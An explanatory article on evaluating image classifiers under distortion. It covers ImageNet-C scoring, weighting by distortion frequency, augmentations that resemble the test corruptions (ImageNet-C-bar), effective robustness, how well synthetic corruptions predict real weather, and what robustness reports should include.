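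A builder who knows the conditions of use can instead weight each level k by its share w_k of the distorted pictures. Suppose that 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3% of the distorted pictures from a traffic camera are at levels 1 to 5. Model A then scores 69.4% and model B 65.1%. For a camera on a foggy mountain pass, the shares might be 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20%, and B would lead by 54.5 to 49.6%. The accuracies in the table give a simple rule. B is better whenever

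$$10\,w_4 + 18\,w_5 > 8\,w_1 + 6\,w_2$$

Even the weighted figure leaves out the undistorted pictures. If 95% of the traffic camera's pictures are clean and A is 82% accurate on those, A's overall error is 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 30.6%, or about 18.6%. The unweighted benchmark error of 46% would overstate the failures by a factor of about 2.5, though it would understate them at a site with constant heavy fog.

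The same calculation shows whether a gain in robustness outweighs the loss of clean accuracy. *AR2* (2025), a method for repairing convolutional networks, reports a 10.1% improvement in mCE on ImageNet-C and a rise in clean error from 22.4% to as much as 24.5%. If the 10.1% means points of mCE, it corresponds to about 8 fewer errors per 100 corrupted pictures. The repaired network then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about a fifth of the pictures are as badly corrupted as those in ImageNet-C. For many systems the share would be much smaller, so a robustness score needs to be reported with the clean accuracy.

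Weighting accuracy by how often each distortion level occurs does not account for how serious the errors are. With the traffic camera's shares, for every 100 distorted pictures, A gets an average of 5.5 more right than B at levels 1 and 2, while B gets 1.24 more right than A at levels 4 and 5. But if an error in heavy distortion is more than about 4.4 times as serious as one in light distortion, B is the better choice, although it makes more errors.

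A builder can estimate the weights by drawing several hundred pictures at random from the camera's archive and matching each to the nearest distortion level. The estimate covers only the seasons in the archive. The weighted average also assumes that simulated fog affects a model as real fog does, that distortions occur one at a time, and that the camera sees the same mixture of objects as the benchmark. It is a better guess at the failure rate than an unweighted average, but measuring that rate requires a trial on pictures from actual use.

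### Training on distortions that resemble the test

A high score can also come from training that resembles the test. Developers often train classifiers on altered copies of their pictures, a technique called data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to say so if they do, but they allow other distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that excluding the test corruptions by name is not enough to keep training from resembling the test.

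The first experiment used networks trained on small CIFAR-10 pictures with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The augmentation program overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like blur.

To measure such resemblance, they described each alteration t by the average change it causes in a network's internal features, f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

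$$d = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

where 𝒜 is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, and the second term averages over random versions of the corruption. They take the minimum, not the average, because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it.

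One study compared 512 augmentation methods, made from all combinations of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between a method's distance from the corruption and test error on it was above 0.6, so classifiers trained with closer methods tended to make fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, with a correlation of 0.27.

If resemblance explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on unlike distortions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built an alternative set, ImageNet-C-bar (its official name has a bar over the C):

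1. They programmed 30 new corruptions, such as sparkles, ripples and patterns of waves, each at ten strengths.
2. They formed groups of five strengths whose errors, for an ordinary network, were spread about as widely as those of ImageNet-C's five levels.
3. They combined groups from ten different corruptions into candidate sets, and kept only candidates whose average error for the ordinary network was within 1% of that on ImageNet-C.
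4. From 100,000 such candidates, they worked out which corruptions contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, and chose the top ten.

The third step ensures that choosing distortions by distance doesn't simply pick the strongest ones. Because this step uses the ordinary network's error as an input, that network's similar errors on the new set (57.7%) and ImageNet-C (58.1%) only confirm that the matching worked. Only the other networks' errors are findings. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and the last column gives the share of each one's improvement over the ordinary network that remains on the new set.

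| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, matches AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new set, it loses nearly all of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. Methods that mix many kinds of change kept more of their gains. The shares kept by the two DeepAugment networks are less certain because other researchers trained them with different settings.

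The comparison is deliberately severe because Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions that are unlike those in ImageNet-C. New distortions in practice may be more similar to ImageNet-C. The results also depend on a few of the ten corruptions. If two were left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

Matching the error of one ResNet-50 did not make the sets equally hard for every model. A small vision transformer had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new set. Mintun and colleagues use this and four similar results to argue that the new set is not harder in general. That supports their explanation, but it also means that the error of a model unlike the reference can differ by 2 or 3 points between the sets for reasons other than its training.

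Repairing a network for one corruption can make it less robust to others. *AR2* repaired networks for one corruption at a time and checked the effect on the others. On ImageNet-C, robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 cases and got worse in the rest, about a third. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one group of distortions and running the final test on a dissimilar group, just as developers use separate photographs for tuning and testing.

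### From simulated distortions to real photographs

Taori and colleagues tested in 2020 whether robustness to simulated distortions goes together with robustness to natural changes in the pictures. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and first removed the influence of clean accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a changed one, and another from 90 to 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops much more. They therefore define effective robustness as

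$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the standard and the changed test, and β is the accuracy on the changed test that models trained in the ordinary way typically reach with the same acc₁. A positive ρ means that a model does better than its clean accuracy predicts.

For models trained with special methods or more data, effective robustness on corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to simulated distortions is at most a weak guide to robustness to natural changes.

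However, ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not foggy or blurred ones. The result shows that training against noise does little to help classifiers handle the general differences between two collections, but it doesn't show that training against simulated fog fails in real fog. Some other results were more favourable. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance may explain the disagreement here as well, with gains carrying over where the natural change looks like the simulated one.

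More direct evidence comes from street scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and compared their performance under 15 simulated corruptions with their performance on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. These are the correlations across models:

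| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute on average but not for every type. The second claim is better supported. A high correlation can arise just because better models do better everywhere, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not remove the influence of performance on clean images, whereas Taori and colleagues did. The correlations of 0.759 and 0.24 therefore measure different things and don't contradict each other. The weak result for night is expected because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. But real fog is a fair test of simulated fog, and simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than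 simulated fog did.

A correlation also reflects the order of the models, not their accuracy. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would be unaffected, but the simulated scores would overestimate real accuracy by 20 points. The study used only severity level 3 and tested segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, so the exact values may not hold for image classification.

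The recent evidence for classification is thinner. In *DINOv3*, the nine networks with an mCE were also tested on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes. The rank correlation between the two results is 0.45, which chance could easily produce with nine models. DINOv2 ranks third on ImageNet-C but eighth on ObjectNet. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, three ways of training a vision transformer ranked differently on natural changes than on ImageNet-C. The researchers give this little weight, because two of the three results rest on a single training run and the corruptions may favour some augmentations over others. Neither comparison isolates natural fog, blur or noise.

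*CNS-Bench* reports that a ResNet-50 trained further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and the benchmark's generated images did better on real photographs with similar shifts and about as well as before on ordinary ones. This shows that training on simulated shifts can help, but it doesn't prove that scores on them predict accuracy on real ones. Anyone building a test set for a particular use should therefore collect a few hundred naturally degraded photographs and check whether models rank in the same order, and have roughly the same accuracy, as on the test set.

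### What a report should contain

Another reader can only recalculate an average, change its weights or judge its relevance if the report includes the figures behind it. ImageNet-C-bar has unusually good documentation and still leaves some gaps:

| What to report | What the account of ImageNet-C-bar gives |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at every level, for each distortion | Errors for each of the ten corruptions, averaged over the five levels |
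| Confidence intervals | Standard deviations over five training runs, but single runs for the networks from other researchers |
| Clean accuracy | Not included in the main table of results |
| Stopping rule | Average error within 1% of that on ImageNet-C, plus a statement that people can still interpret the images |
| Reference model | A ResNet-50 with a named training procedure |
| Exclusions | 20 of 30 candidate corruptions, with the ranking used to choose among them |
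| Training exposure | The augmentation behind each network in the main comparison |

The missing curves matter most because, without them, readers cannot tell whether AugMix's lead over Patch Gaussian holds at mild levels of distortion, which are probably the most common in use, or comes mainly from strong distortion. With the clean errors, readers could also see whether an augmentation's gains came with more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

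The standard deviations measure how much the result changes when the same training procedure is repeated. Measuring how much it would change with other photographs requires the intervals described earlier for copies of one photograph. A report should include both the standard deviations and the intervals, because either can be larger. Stopping training early can change the result even more. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, one network's score on ImageNet-C rose by 6.1 points between an early stop and the end of its planned training, which is more than the gap between any two training methods after training had finished.

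Training exposure is the hardest item to complete. For a network trained only on ImageNet, a list of augmentations is nearly enough. But one of the additional models tested on ImageNet-C-bar was trained on a very large collection of web pictures, and a list of augmentations doesn't show how many of those were already noisy or blurred. For such a model, the report should name the training collection and either state that nobody has checked it for similar distortions or give the result of a search like the one Li and colleagues made.

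Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading compressed files, which they warn can affect results. They also published their code, so others can fill in the missing curves and clean-image errors without rebuilding the set.
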